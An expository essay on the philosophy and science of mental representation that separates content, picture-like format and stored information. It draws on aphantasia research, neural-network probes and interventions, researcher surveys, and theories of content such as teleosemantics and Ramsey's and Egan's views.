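# Three meanings of "representation" in minds and neural networks: content, inner pictures and stored information

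## Three questions asked with one word

A mental representation is a state in a person or animal that stands for something else, such as a place, a face, a fact or tomorrow's appointment. Psychologists and neuroscientists explain seeing, remembering and planning by describing how such states arise and what effects they have. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the same word for the numerical states inside artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots and image generators. The idea is very old. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Aristotle compared the senses to wax, which takes the imprint of a signet ring without its iron or gold.

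A ring's imprint in wax combines three things that people still mean by "representation". It has the shape of the ring, it remains after the ring is gone, and a person who finds it can take it as a sign of that ring. In a brain or a computer, these three things can occur separately, and claims about each need different evidence.

The content of a state, such as a belief or a firing pattern, is what the state is about and how it presents the world. That presentation can be wrong. Someone who believes that the pharmacy closes at six, when it closes at five, has a belief that misrepresents the pharmacy. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation I*, treats this as the least demanding notion of representation in use, since it covers anything that can be true or false or that refers to something, whatever it is made of and however it is organised. Philosophers have long disputed what gives a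 state its content.

An inner picture is a more specific kind of representation. Its parts stand for parts of the thing shown, and the relations among them mirror spatial relations in that thing. Psychologists call this organisation depictive, and the question here is whether a state is laid out like a picture. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) illustrated the idea by comparing an image of a car with the phrase "my car". The rear portion of the image stands for the rear portion of the car, but the word "my" stands for no part of the car.

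Stored information is a lasting change in a system from which something about earlier input can later be recovered or used. Information can be recoverable without being used by the system that stores it. A forester can tell a tree's age by counting its rings, but, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, nothing in the tree reads them. The rings are informative to an onlooker but have no downstream use, meaning that what they record doesn't affect what the tree later does. A memory that helps its owner find the way home is both informative to an onlooker and used downstream.

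The distinction matters because people often argue from "it has no inner pictures" to "it represents nothing", about both human minds and AI models. This moves from a claim about layout to a claim about content. Similar ideas appear in the research literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* describes an often unspoken assumption that any mental imagery must consist of inner pictures. Dienes and Perner's *The Many Problems of Representation* describes a style of argument in the study of perception that starts from the finding that a task needs less rich representations than psychologists had supposed, and concludes that it needs none.

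### Vehicle, content and format

Three more terms help distinguish the questions. Suppose a tourist has a map of a street, written directions for walking down it, and a photograph of it. All three can contain the information that the bakery is next to the church.

The vehicle is the physical thing that carries the content. For the tourist's map, it is a sheet of paper with ink on it. In a brain it may be a pattern of firing neurons, and in a neural network a set of numbers. Vehicle and content can change independently. If the tourist spills coffee on a corner of the map, it still shows the bakery next to the church. If the bakery moves to another street, the map is now wrong, though the paper hasn't changed. Researchers also use the word "vehicle" to discuss a brain state without committing themselves on what it is about, or whether it is about anything.

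Format is the way a vehicle is organised, and the tourist's papers differ in format. Each region of the photograph stands for a region of the visible street, and neighbouring regions stand for neighbouring parts of the scene. A photograph therefore cannot show the church without showing it at some size and from some angle, a point that Kosslyn and colleagues make about depictive formats generally. The list of directions can mention the church without specifying either. "Turn left at the bakery; the church is next door" also leaves out the height of the steeple and the colour of the door, and no part of the word "church" stands for part of the church.

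The map falls between a picture and a sentence. Distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground, so the map depicts the layout of the street. But the small cross that marks the church is a conventional sign, and its arms do not stand for the building's walls. A single vehicle can therefore be like a picture in one respect and like a sentence in another, so the question of whether a brain state "is a picture" may not have a yes-or-no answer.

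Some formats also have no familiar counterpart on paper. If the tourist photographs the street with a phone, the phone stores a compressed file, which is a long row of numbers, and builds a picture on the screen when somebody opens it. The file and the picture have nearly the same content in different formats.

### The kitchen windows

A colleague asks a woman on a business trip how many windows her kitchen has. She pauses and says "three".

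Her answer expresses a thought whose content is that her kitchen has three windows. Dienes and Perner distinguish the thing a thought is directed at, which they call its target, from the way the thought presents that thing. Here the target is the actual kitchen, hundreds of miles away, and the thought is true if the kitchen is as the thought presents it. If builders bricked up one of the windows yesterday, she is mistaken, even though the change made no difference to anything in her head. Someone checking her answer therefore has to look at the kitchen, because examining her brain would not show whether the answer is true.

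How she reached the answer is a separate question. Many people say they picture the room and count, but others say they don't. Zeman, Dewar and Della Sala (2015), in *Lives without imagery*, questioned 21 people with little or no voluntary visual imagery since birth, which the paper named aphantasia. They were able to count the windows in their house or apartment when asked, and said they had used "knowledge", "memory" or "subvisual" models. The participants had volunteered after recognising themselves in a magazine article, so the sample can't show how common the condition is.

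Zeman, Milton and colleagues (2020), in *Phantasia*, asked a much larger group the same question: 2,000 people with aphantasia, 200 with exceptionally vivid imagery, and 200 with mid-range scores on a standard imagery questionnaire. The people with aphantasia were far less likely than either of the other groups to report using visual imagery for the task. They instead reported a non-visual sense of the space, imagined movement, or simply knowing. These answers are people's own descriptions of their strategies, which can be inaccurate.

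The people with aphantasia may still have used something picture-like when they counted. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, argues that questionnaires about vividness miss an important difference between visual-object imagery (how things look, including their colour and surface detail) and spatial imagery (where things are in relation to one another and to the viewer). On his account, many people with aphantasia lack visual-object imagery but keep spatial imagery. Part of his evidence comes from tests of mental rotation, in which people judge whether two drawings show the same solid shape turned to a different angle. People with aphantasia showed the same pattern of accuracy and response time across angles as other people.

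The woman could have reached the answer "three" in at least three ways, which correspond roughly to the tourist's papers. She may have used something like a photograph of the kitchen, or something like a floor plan that shows the positions of the windows but no colours or curtains. Or she may have already remembered the number as a fact, perhaps because she once had to order three blinds. The content of her answer is the same in each case.

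She probably can't settle the matter by introspection. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, argues that when people think they are examining a mental image, they are contemplating what the state is about, some possible arrangement of the visible world, and that they learn nothing from this about the state's form. Ryder argues more cautiously that introspection may be a reliable guide to content, but that it is at least very doubtful that it also registers the properties of the neural vehicle. If the woman reports that her image looks just like her kitchen, she has told her colleague what she is thinking of, but not what format the state has. Evidence about the format has to come from elsewhere, such as response times or recordings of brain activity.

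The last part of the example is the history behind the answer. The woman once saw the kitchen windows, and this left a lasting change in her that still lets her say how many there were. Neuroscientists call the physical change behind a particular memory an engram. To establish that she has stored information about the windows, one would want to know whether her answer depends on that earlier experience. A colleague who has never visited her home might correctly guess "three" because many kitchens in that part of town have three windows. He would then have a true thought about her kitchen without having stored anything from an encounter with it. But the woman keeps her record of the old kitchen even after the builders have made her answer false.

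### Temporary and lasting states

The woman's thought about the windows lasted a few seconds, but what made it possible had been in place for years, even while she was asleep or thinking about something else. Ryder similarly distinguishes stored representations, such as memories, from active ones, such as a current perception. Beliefs can also be stored without being active. Most people believe that the United States is in North America, but hardly any of them are thinking about it at a given moment.

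One lasting state can support many temporary ones. The same memory of the kitchen may let the woman say where the kettle is, whether a larger table would fit, and which side gets the morning sun, although she may never have asked herself any of these questions before. The memory is therefore not a collection of finished thoughts.

The two kinds of state can also differ in format. Kosslyn and colleagues, who defend inner pictures, began from an analogy with a computer that draws a display on a screen from stored data. They proposed that a visual image is a temporary spatial display which the mind generates from more abstract representations in long-term memory. If they are right, the woman has an inner picture while she counts but none in long-term memory. A researcher who found no pictures there would therefore not have refuted the proposal. Finding her stored memories also wouldn't show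 that anything like a picture appears when she uses them.

### Activations, weights, probes and interventions

An artificial neural network also has temporary and lasting states, and they are easier to tell apart than those of a brain. It consists of many simple units in successive layers. Its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, first becomes a list of numbers. Each unit then multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers of its own, called weights, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the sum. In a common design, the unit passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −0.3 that receives 2 and 1 computes 1.0 − 0.3 and passes on 0.7. If it receives 0 and 1, the sum is −0.3 and it passes on 0.

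The values that the units pass on are the network's activations, and they change with the input. The weights stayed the same in both calculations. They are set during training, when a program runs the network on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the network, so whatever it has kept from its training examples must be stored in the weights.

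Dienes and Perner remark that psychologists readily count a network's patterns of activation as representations, because they are used to thinking of representations as active or inactive, but sometimes deny that its weights are representations. Dienes and Perner think weights can qualify. If learning has shaped a pattern of weights to match an enduring regularity in the world, so that the rest of the network can do its job, then on their view the pattern represents that regularity, and can misrepresent it.

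Researchers study activations with two basic tools, one of which is the probe. Suppose a network answers questions about photographs of kitchens. A researcher records the activations in one layer for several thousand photographs and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict from those activations alone how many windows each kitchen has. She then tests the probe on new photographs. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about the number of windows in a form that the probe can extract. But the original photograph contained that information too, and the probe's success does not establish that the network uses it. Ryder, writing about minds, gives a similar example. A city dweller who dislikes tall buildings trims his hedge so that it exactly hides the skyline. The top of the hedge now matches the skyline, but it is far from obvious that it represents the buildings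 until somebody uses the match, for example to pick out the tallest one to visit.

A researcher can test whether a network uses the information in its activations by intervening on them. The researcher takes the activations for a kitchen with two windows, changes them to resemble those for a kitchen with three, and lets the remaining layers run. If the answer changes from "two" to "three" and the answers about wall colour and furniture stay the same, the altered activations have a downstream effect that is specific to windows. If nothing changes, the network may not use the information the probe found, or it may also store that information elsewhere. Neither result directly shows whether the activations are arranged like a picture. To find that out, the researcher would have to examine how the values for neighbouring parts of the kitchen relate to one another and whether later layers depend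 on that arrangement.

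## How researchers use the word

Scientists who write that a brain area "represents" something seldom say what they mean. In *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) looked for papers on "neural representation" and found a great many that used the term but very few that examined it. He therefore wrote to researchers to ask what they meant by it.

### Asking for a definition

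Vilarroya chose two fields that measure the brain in very different ways. One studies place cells, neurons in the hippocampus, deep in the brain, that fire mainly when an animal is in a particular spot. The other uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Researchers in that field apply decoders, which are probes trained on brain recordings.

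Vilarroya selected papers published between 2010 and 2015 that used "representation" to mean standing for something in the world, and excluded uses such as "Figure 1 represents the position of the cell". This left 266 authors, 134 who wrote about place cells and 132 who wrote about decoding. To avoid dictionary answers, he asked them for their intuitive definition of representation. He also asked whether one could measure it, and how. He received 102 replies.

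All but one of these authors described two components, one inside the animal and one usually in its environment, and broadly agreed that the first stands for the second. They used different verbs for this relation, and Vilarroya sorted those verbs into four families.

Some researchers wrote that neural activity "points to" or "designates" a feature of the world. This usage comes closest to a claim about content alone, but it doesn't explain how the activity comes to be about that feature rather than another.

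Others wrote that neural activity "carries information" about the feature, a phrase that Vilarroya notes can mean two things. In the first sense, from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, information measures how strongly a cell's activity depends on a rat's position. Suppose a rat spends half its time on each side of a box, and a cell is active 90% of the time when the rat is on the left and 10% of the time when it is on the right. The information is then about 0.53 bits, where one full bit would be enough to tell which side the rat is on with certainty. This figure is an average, and it doesn't make any single burst of firing an error. In the second sense, the information is whatever the firing is about. If the firing is about the rat's being on the left, it is wrong whenever it happens on the right. According to Vilarroya, place-cell researchers usually mean the first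 and decoding researchers the second.

A third group of verbs was "encode" and "code". These suggest that elements of a neural pattern, such as the rate or timing of its spikes, correspond formally to the feature. That is partly a claim about format, but a code, like the phone's compressed file, doesn't have to be laid out like a picture.

The last family of verbs was "map", "model", "mirror", "picture" and "copy". These come closest to describing an inner picture, although most of them imply something weaker. For example, the activity evoked by different smells could mirror the similarities among those smells without having any spatial layout. Vilarroya adds that a patient researcher can find some mapping between almost any two patterns, so a resemblance explains little unless someone specifies which mapping matters.

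He also warns against treating the verbs as signs of rival theories, since one researcher could use all four without contradiction. His survey is therefore good evidence that neuroscientists describe representation in different ways, but weaker evidence that they disagree about it.

Stored information hardly comes up in the replies. One author mentioned that the same pattern of activity could later be used for "retrieval of memory about the previous experience". Vilarroya builds such remarks into a requirement he calls self-containment, which is that a neural pattern must be able to do its job when the thing it stands for is absent. This requirement still applies to temporary activity, not to the lasting change that lets the pattern return. Researchers probably mention stored information so rarely because both fields study activity as it happens.

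The authors required little else of a representation. Many accepted any reliable statistical measure, and any scale from single cells to large networks. But one warned that some supposed representations would be informative to the experimenter yet have no direct relation to how the brain works. Vilarroya gives the example of a neural pattern that responds only to things weighing less than 125 grams. He argues that before calling this a representation of that category, a researcher needs independent evidence that the category matters to the animal, which in practice means looking for consequences in its behaviour.

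### Asking which descriptions fit

People may not apply a word the way they define it. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) therefore gave researchers descriptions of brain responses and asked which words fitted them. After exclusions from 736 completed surveys, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

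Participants read about a fictional experiment in which people looked at faces and other things, such as houses, while researchers recorded from the fusiform face area, a brain region known for responding to faces. Participants then rated six descriptions of the brain's response on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"), where 4 meant neither. In three of the descriptions ("represents", "is about" and "identifies"), the response stands for something. Two others ("responds to" and "processes") are causal. Favela and Machery included the sixth, "carries information about", to see which of the others it would resemble.

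Each participant took part in four studies, in random order. In one study, half read that the recording came from a single neuron and half that it came from the whole area. Their ratings differed very little. In another, the area responded either to faces alone or to both faces and houses. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when it responded to faces alone, but Favela and Machery found no clear effect among neuroscientists.

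In the third study, Favela and Machery compared a brain area whose activity merely correlated with faces to one that also belonged to a wider network. They found no sign that participants thought a role in the rest of the brain made a response more of a representation. In the last study, an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house, and participants rated whether it had made a mistake, for example by misrepresenting the house.

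Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the causal descriptions and the phrase "carries information about". On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that the response represented its stimulus. Their ratings clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting between people who were sure it did and people who were sure it didn't. Yet when Favela and Machery asked directly whether cognition involves representations, the overwhelming majority in all three disciplines said yes.

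In a comment on Favela and Machery's *Precis* of the study (2024), Inman Harvey, a long-standing critic of the concept, suggested one possible way to reconcile these answers. On his account, some researchers treat representations as already understood and use them to explain behaviour, while others think representations themselves need explaining. Both groups can say yes to the general question without noticing how much they disagree. Favela and Machery accepted the distinction but thought it left the concept just as unclear.

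Participants may also have had a demanding notion of representation and found the fictional evidence too weak. The third study is some evidence against this, because describing the area as part of a network didn't raise their ratings. But an intervention would have been stronger evidence of downstream use than being part of a network.

Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would be willing to speak of error, but neuroscientists and psychologists tended to disagree that the area had misrepresented the house. Philosophers were less reluctant. Favela and Machery explained the result by comparing representations with natural signs. A map can misrepresent a city, but smoke, a natural sign of fire, doesn't misrepresent anything when there is no fire. They concluded that many scientists don't distinguish representations from natural signs when they talk about the brain.

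A commenter on the *Precis* suggested another reading of their data, that scientists may want to know much more about what a brain area is doing before they call its response a mistake. Favela and Machery conceded that they couldn't rule this out, but noted that the area's role in face processing is well known. The doubt is reasonable, because a researcher who calls a response to a house an error needs a view of what the response is about, and a record of when the area responds doesn't provide that by itself.

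### Whether the uncertainty is a defect

Favela and Machery took their results as support for making the concept more precise or dropping it. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the study, argues that this doesn't follow. The participants sorted brain responses into representations and non-representations, but scientists also use concepts in other ways. Some researchers study misinformation by treating it as a virus, which lets them borrow mathematical models from epidemiology. They would presumably give odd answers if asked whether a particular false rumour is a virus, but those answers would reveal little about whether the concept helps them.

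*Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) extends the objection and proposes a different kind of experiment. A psychologist could have two groups of scientists do the same research task, prompt each group to think about it with a different concept, and compare how well they do.

Richmond is right that unsure answers to short descriptions don't show that a concept is useless. But the comparison with viruses is limited, because researchers who model misinformation as a virus know that it isn't one, while most of Favela and Machery's participants said that cognition involves representations. If they meant this literally, it is fair to ask what would make it true of a given brain state, and the survey suggests that many of them aren't sure.

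Favela and Machery have changed their recommendation. In a 2022 preprint, they called the status quo "untenable". The published paper was neutral between reforming the concept and eliminating it. In the *Precis* they doubted that either would work, because philosophers have little influence on how neuroscientists talk and the word is already everywhere. They added a third option, accepting the imprecision. Biologists in different fields use "gene" loosely, and this may help them talk to one another. Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go?*, calls accepting the imprecision "a sad fate for a concept as deep and important as representation".

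By 2025 Favela and Machery had somewhat different preferences. Middlebrooks (2025), in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, brought them together with three of their critics for a podcast. Favela said he would rather get rid of the term. Machery had become sceptical of attempts to reform a science's concepts from outside, because users soon ignore or alter the definitions that philosophers propose. Rosa Cao, a philosopher trained in neuroscience, gave temperature as an example of a concept that working scientists had made precise themselves. Machery agreed, but noted that by one historian's account this took hundreds of years.

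A more optimistic view is that neuroscientists can't yet use the word precisely. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that the word marks a goal, to explain how nervous systems perceive, remember and decide, and that nobody knows yet which neural properties will feature in those explanations. Their example is neurons in the retina, which respond to pressure on the eyeball as well as to light. Scientists say that these neurons represent light and not pressure because they connect the response to light with seeing. On this view, what the neurons represent depends partly on which ability researchers want to explain, and not on firing patterns alone.

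This is a good reason not to impose one definition on all of neuroscience, but a much weaker reason to leave a particular claim vague. Someone who has trained a successful decoder can say so without waiting for a theory of memory or perception. In the same podcast, Cao saw little harm in neuroscientists using the word loosely. She objected only to moving from a loose use to a claim about mental representation, which gives the appearance of explaining something that nobody has explained. Machery thought that neuroscientists do keep the two uses apart. His survey with Favela can't settle this, because its fictional experiments were about responses in the brain, not what the person was thinking.

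### Other ways to divide the uses

Several authors have tried to sort the senses of the word instead of choosing one. Shanon's *Representations* (1991) surveys its senses in cognitive science and notes that different senses seem to go with different reasons for thinking that representations exist. A good reason to believe in one kind of representation may therefore not support another.

Some neuroscientists arguably also use the word for states that have no content. A neural state might represent a feature by displaying it, much as a tailor's swatch displays a weave. The swatch has the weave itself, so a customer can see the weave by looking at it, and the swatch doesn't need to be true or false about the cloth on the roll. If some neuroscientists do mean this, evidence for a representation in their sense isn't by itself evidence of a state that is about something.

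In The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, sixteen researchers from neuroscience, philosophy and neighbouring fields called for a catalogue of the senses in which "representation" is used. They disagree about what representation is and wanted a list that favoured no theory. The uses they describe range from a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to a model of the world that an animal can consult when the original cause is absent. The central pattern generator, a neural circuit that produces the rhythm of movements such as walking, illustrates the weak end of this range. Its cells' activity may correlate with the position and speed of a leg, but the circuit can drive the leg without explicitly representing it.

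AI researchers may use the word differently from cognitive scientists. Favela and Machery did not survey computer scientists, so their results can't show how AI researchers use it. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon summarise Nina Poth and Annika Schuster's argument that the AI concept differs fundamentally from the one in cognitive science in how it treats content, the possibility of misrepresentation, and use.

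The division into content, inner pictures and stored information is therefore one useful way among several to sort uses of the word. The Transmitter group's range orders uses by how much they require, while the three-way division separates them by the question a researcher is asking. For a cell in the walking circuit, a researcher could ask whether its firing can misrepresent the leg's position, whether the layout of the cells around it mirrors the layout of the leg, or whether the circuit stores any information about earlier steps. Knowing that the cell's firing correlates with the leg's position isn't enough to answer any of these questions.

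## States that are about something

Correlation alone doesn't give a state content, but most theories of content start from it. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, uses research on frogs to explain why correlation is appealing. Vision scientists find a structure in the frog's brain that fires when something moves in the frog's field of view, and they call the structure a motion detector. It is natural to think that the structure is about motion simply because it fires when there is motion.

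The structure may fire when nothing has moved. Calling that firing a mistake requires an account of content on which it was still about motion. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, lists what philosophers usually ask of such an account. It should assign each state a definite content and allow for misrepresentation. It should be naturalistic, which means that it explains content in terms that don't already involve meaning, such as causes or evolutionary history. It should also fit the way scientists actually assign contents.

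### Dogs, foxes and the best-correlated condition

Mutual information, the measure of correlation that came to 0.53 bits for the cell in the rat's brain, builds on Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with probability p, the uncertainty about it, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit when p is one half, and to 0 when the answer is certain. The mutual information between a state S and a condition C is the uncertainty about C before anyone looks at the state, minus the average uncertainty that remains after looking:

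I(S; C) = H(C) − H(C | S)

Suppose a cat has 100 encounters with other animals. Forty are with dogs, 10 are with foxes and 50 are with neither. A state in the cat's brain switches on for every dog and every fox, and for nothing else.

The condition "dog or fox" holds in 50 of the 100 encounters, so the uncertainty about it is 1 bit. Knowing the state removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the state and the condition is also 1 bit.

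A dog is present in 40 of the 100 encounters, which gives an uncertainty of about 0.97 bits. When the state is off, there is never a dog, so no uncertainty remains. The state is on in 50 encounters, 40 of them with a dog, which leaves an uncertainty of H(0.8), or about 0.72 bits. The average remaining uncertainty over all encounters is therefore about 0.36 bits, so the state carries about 0.61 bits of information about whether a dog is present.

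Suppose that a state is about whichever condition it carries most information about. The cat's state is then about "dog or fox", so it is never in error when a fox switches it on. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction in logic is a claim joined by "or". The problem is particularly associated with Jerry Fodor.

The problem remains even if foxes are rare. If the cat met 40 dogs, one fox and 59 other animals, the state would carry about 0.90 bits of information about dogs, but about 0.98 bits about "dog or fox". For any state, one can list everything that switches it on, joined by "or", and no other condition will correlate with the state better.

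Two further problems have the same source. A chain of causes connects the dog to the cat's brain state, and it includes a dog-like pattern of light on the cat's retina. Egan points out that every link in this chain seems to qualify as what the state is about. The pattern on the retina may even correlate with the state better than the dog does, since a good photograph of a dog produces the same pattern. The second problem is that mutual information is symmetric. The cat's brain state carries exactly as much information about the presence of dogs as their presence carries about the state, but no one thinks that a dog represents the cat's brain state.

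Some philosophers have tried to keep correlation and add a condition. Fred Dretske once proposed that content depends only on what switches the state on during a special learning period. If the young cat met dogs and no foxes, its state is about dogs, and later foxes produce errors. But a fox would also have switched the state on during that period if the cat had met one, and it is hard to see why what the state is about should depend on the cat happening not to meet one. Fodor himself suggested that foxes switch the state on only because dogs do. If dogs stopped having this effect, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, dogs would still have it. This correctly makes the state about dogs if the dependence runs that way, but it is far from obvious what in the cat would make it do so.

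### Function fixed by selection or learning

A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast has given a false alarm, even in a kitchen where toast sets it off far more often than fire does. People installed it to warn them of fires, and that purpose determines what counts as an error. Teleosemantics, from the Greek *telos* for purpose, applies the same idea to states that nobody designed. Natural selection can give such a state its function, and on some versions of the view, so can an animal's own learning. Ruth Millikan first developed teleosemantics, and Dretske, Nicholas Shea and others have since developed their own versions.

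The cat's state might have survived, in the species or in this cat's habits, because it made cats run from dogs, which chase them. Running from foxes would have contributed nothing, since adult cats have little to fear from them. On this explanation, the state has the function of indicating dogs, so when it switches on for a fox, it misrepresents the fox as a dog. The 10 foxes now count as errors, although the correlation has not changed.

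Cummins illustrates Millikan's version with the dance of honeybees. Other bees use the angle of a returning bee's dance to find flowers. The angle doesn't correlate with the location of flowers any better than with many other things, such as the absence of a cloud of insecticide in that direction. On Millikan's view, the dance is about flowers because past successes in finding flowers this way explain why bees still dance and respond to dances. Those successes needn't be common. An animal that runs from a harmless animal loses much less than one that ignores a predator, so natural selection can favour a state that is wrong most of the time. A theory based on correlation alone has great difficulty accounting for such a state.

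The best-known objection is a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles an exact physical copy of Davidson. This "Swampman" walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to remember them. But it has no ancestors and has learned nothing. If content depends on history, none of its states is about anything, even though they are physically identical to Davidson's.

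A defender of teleosemantics can accept this result and reply that a theory of actual animals needn't respect intuitions about a freak accident. But the objection behind the story is harder to dismiss. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, argue that a state's history lies outside the animal and so can't play a causal role within it now. Two cats with identical brains and different ancestries would run from the same dog in the same way.

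How much this objection matters depends on what content is meant to do. The history of the heart explains why animals have hearts and what counts as heart failure, but it plays no part in pumping blood. If content is meant to set a standard for error in the same way, the objection matters little. It is serious for anyone who hopes that what a state is about will explain what the animal does next.

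Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya want the standard of correctness to come from the animal itself. A person who mistakes a rope for a snake expects it to move and perhaps to bite, and when it does neither, she can find out that she was wrong. On their view, her state is about snakes and not ropes because she can discover this sort of mistake. The proposal works well for a person who can walk over and look. But it implies that an animal that never checks can't misrepresent anything, and many scientists would want to say that such an animal does misrepresent things.

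### What calling a state a representation explains

Ramsey (2007) argues in *Representation Reconsidered* that even a perfect theory of content would leave open what makes a state function as a representation. Anyone who says that a brain contains representations must also describe what those states do in the system and show that this is recognisably the work of a representation. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge. Suppose a biologist claims that an organ contains a pump, but says that the pump only absorbs a certain chemical. She has described something that works as a sponge, and although it may explain something, it doesn't explain anything as a pump.

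What a state is about and how it is used are separate questions. A compass needle indicates north because its position depends on the earth's magnetic field, but someone could understand the magnetism fully without knowing that people use compasses to find their way. Nobody inside a brain reads its states as a traveller reads a compass, so the theorist has to explain how a brain uses a representation without assuming a small intelligent reader in the head.

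Ramsey thinks Millikan and Dretske fail this challenge in opposite ways. Millikan says another part of the system "consumes" the representation, but Ramsey thinks she leaves it unclear what consuming could be inside a brain. Dretske describes the job in mechanical terms. For him, a representation is a state that responds reliably to some condition, causes behaviour, and has that role because of the condition it responds to. Ramsey objects that too many other things fit this description.

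In *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book, Tonneau (2011) retells one of Ramsey's examples. Pulling a gun's trigger moves the firing pin, which fires the gun. Designers put the pin there to do this, yet nobody thinks it represents the pulling of the trigger. If the cat's state only connects dogs with running away, it is hard to say what is added by calling it a representation of dogs instead of a switch. This worry may help explain why neuroscientists in Favela and Machery's survey accepted that a brain area "responds to" faces but were reluctant to say that it had made a mistake about a house.

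Much of what neuroscientists call representation consists of cells that respond reliably to something, and Ramsey accepts that, under this demand, most such cells represent nothing. He thinks the alternative is worse, because "representation" would then mean little more than "inner cause" and no imaginable theory of the mind could fail to be representational.

### Structural correspondence

Ramsey thinks maps pass the test. A rat that has learned a maze may have a set of brain states whose relations to one another match the relations among places in the maze. For instance, if two junctions are connected, activity can pass between the corresponding states. The rat can use this structure in place of the maze to work out a detour without first running down every passage. Ramsey considers this use recognisably representational. Cummins has also defended a theory based on shared structure. The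 relations don't have to be spatial, so a representation of this kind need not be an inner picture.

The standard objection is that correspondences are too easy to find. Egan gives the example of a machine that adds. One of its physical states stands for 2 and another for 3, and together they cause a state that stands for 5. If we assign each state twice the number, so that the same three states stand for 4, 6 and 10, every sum still comes out right. The machine's structure therefore doesn't determine whether the first state stands for 2 or for 4. Similarly, the rat's inner map matches the maze, but it also matches every other maze with that layout and any electrical circuit with the same connections.

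Ramsey answers that the task determines the map's content. According to Tonneau, his reply is that the inner map is about this particular maze because the rat is running this maze. This also explains why the map is wrong if it has an open passage where the maze has a wall, even if it perfectly matches a different maze in the next room.

How a state is used narrows down what it could be about, but somebody still has to say what the task is. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that a rat in a maze is both navigating and looking for food. The texture of the walls is irrelevant to navigation, but it matters a great deal if the quickest way to the food is to climb out. Researchers who describe the task differently will therefore tend to find different contents in the same brain states.

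Tonneau has a more radical doubt. Ramsey observes that driftwood that happens to form the shape of a map represents nothing until somebody uses it as a map. Tonneau thinks this reasoning threatens every inner representation, including those Ramsey accepts, because nobody inside the head uses a brain state as people use maps. Ramsey would have to reply that the rat's problem-solving machinery is a user of the required kind. Much of their disagreement is about whether this answers the objection or only restates Ramsey's claim.

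### Content as an explanatory gloss

Egan draws a different lesson from these difficulties. If scientists assign contents successfully even though no naturalistic relation picks out a single content, perhaps something else guides them. She thinks that the vehicles and their causes and effects are real, but that the choice of content depends partly on what the scientist is trying to explain.

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, develops the idea with a model of reaching by Shadmehr and Wise. To pick up a cup, the brain has to work out how far to move the hand and in which direction. In the model, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the cup. If the hand is 10 cm to the right of a fixed point and 20 cm ahead of it, and the cup is 25 cm to the right and 40 cm ahead, the hand must move 15 cm to the right and 20 cm forward. A sailor who knows her own position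 and that of some treasure, both measured from her home port, can set her course by the same subtraction.

Egan distinguishes two kinds of content here. The states of the reaching mechanism have mathematical content because they stand for the quantities in a subtraction, and they would have this content wherever the mechanism was. They also stand for the positions of a hand and a cup. Egan calls this cognitive content, and the states have it only because the mechanism is in an animal that reaches for things. Scientists assign cognitive content to show how the mathematics helps explain the ability they set out to study. Egan calls it a gloss on the theory, meaning that it makes the explanation easier to follow but isn't part of the theory proper.

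She illustrates how much depends on convenience with an imaginary visual mechanism, Visua. On Earth its states correlate with the edges of objects, so a textbook calls them representations of edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism responds to shadows, which also helps its owner see. A publisher who wants to sell one book on both planets has the author describe the states as representing "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. The new description is no less accurate, but readers find it a nuisance, and sales fall.

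On this account, a state can still misrepresent, but in a weaker sense. In poor light, Visua may respond to a shadow on Earth as it usually responds to an edge. Its computation is correct, and the response is wrong only relative to the task of seeing what is where. Whether the cat's state is in error also depends on what someone wants to explain. Someone who wants to explain how cats escape from dogs will say that the state means "dog" and that foxes produce errors. A colleague who studies how the cat's visual system sorts shapes may prefer "animal with a dog-like outline", and then a fox with that outline produces no error.

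One objection to Egan's account is that it makes the content of an animal's states depend on people who study animals, although cats presumably got things wrong long before there were scientists. The account also threatens a regress, because the scientists' own interests are states with content, which must come from somewhere. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya raise a similar regress against teleosemantics, and it seems to apply more directly to Egan. She has a partial defence, because her account concerns the states that cognitive scientists posit inside a person or animal, not the beliefs and wishes of the whole person. The scientists' interests may therefore get their content in some other way. But that leaves unanswered the older question of how anything comes to be about anything. Egan at least keeps content as a useful part of scientific practice, unlike philosophers who deny that such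 states have any.

### Carrying information, being usable and being used

Experimenters can't put off their work until this dispute is settled. Baker and colleagues, who include neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists, sort researchers' claims about representation into three levels. A researcher may mean that a state carries information about something, that it carries the information in a form the system could use, or that the system does use the information.

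The least demanding claim that a state represents something requires only a genuine statistical dependence between the two. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. Testing for this dependence is useful mainly for ruling out candidates, since a state that carries no information about dogs is unlikely to represent them. But the test doesn't identify a single content. For example, certain cells early in the visual system respond to a bright patch beside a dark one at a particular angle, so they carry information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and the texture of a surface at once.

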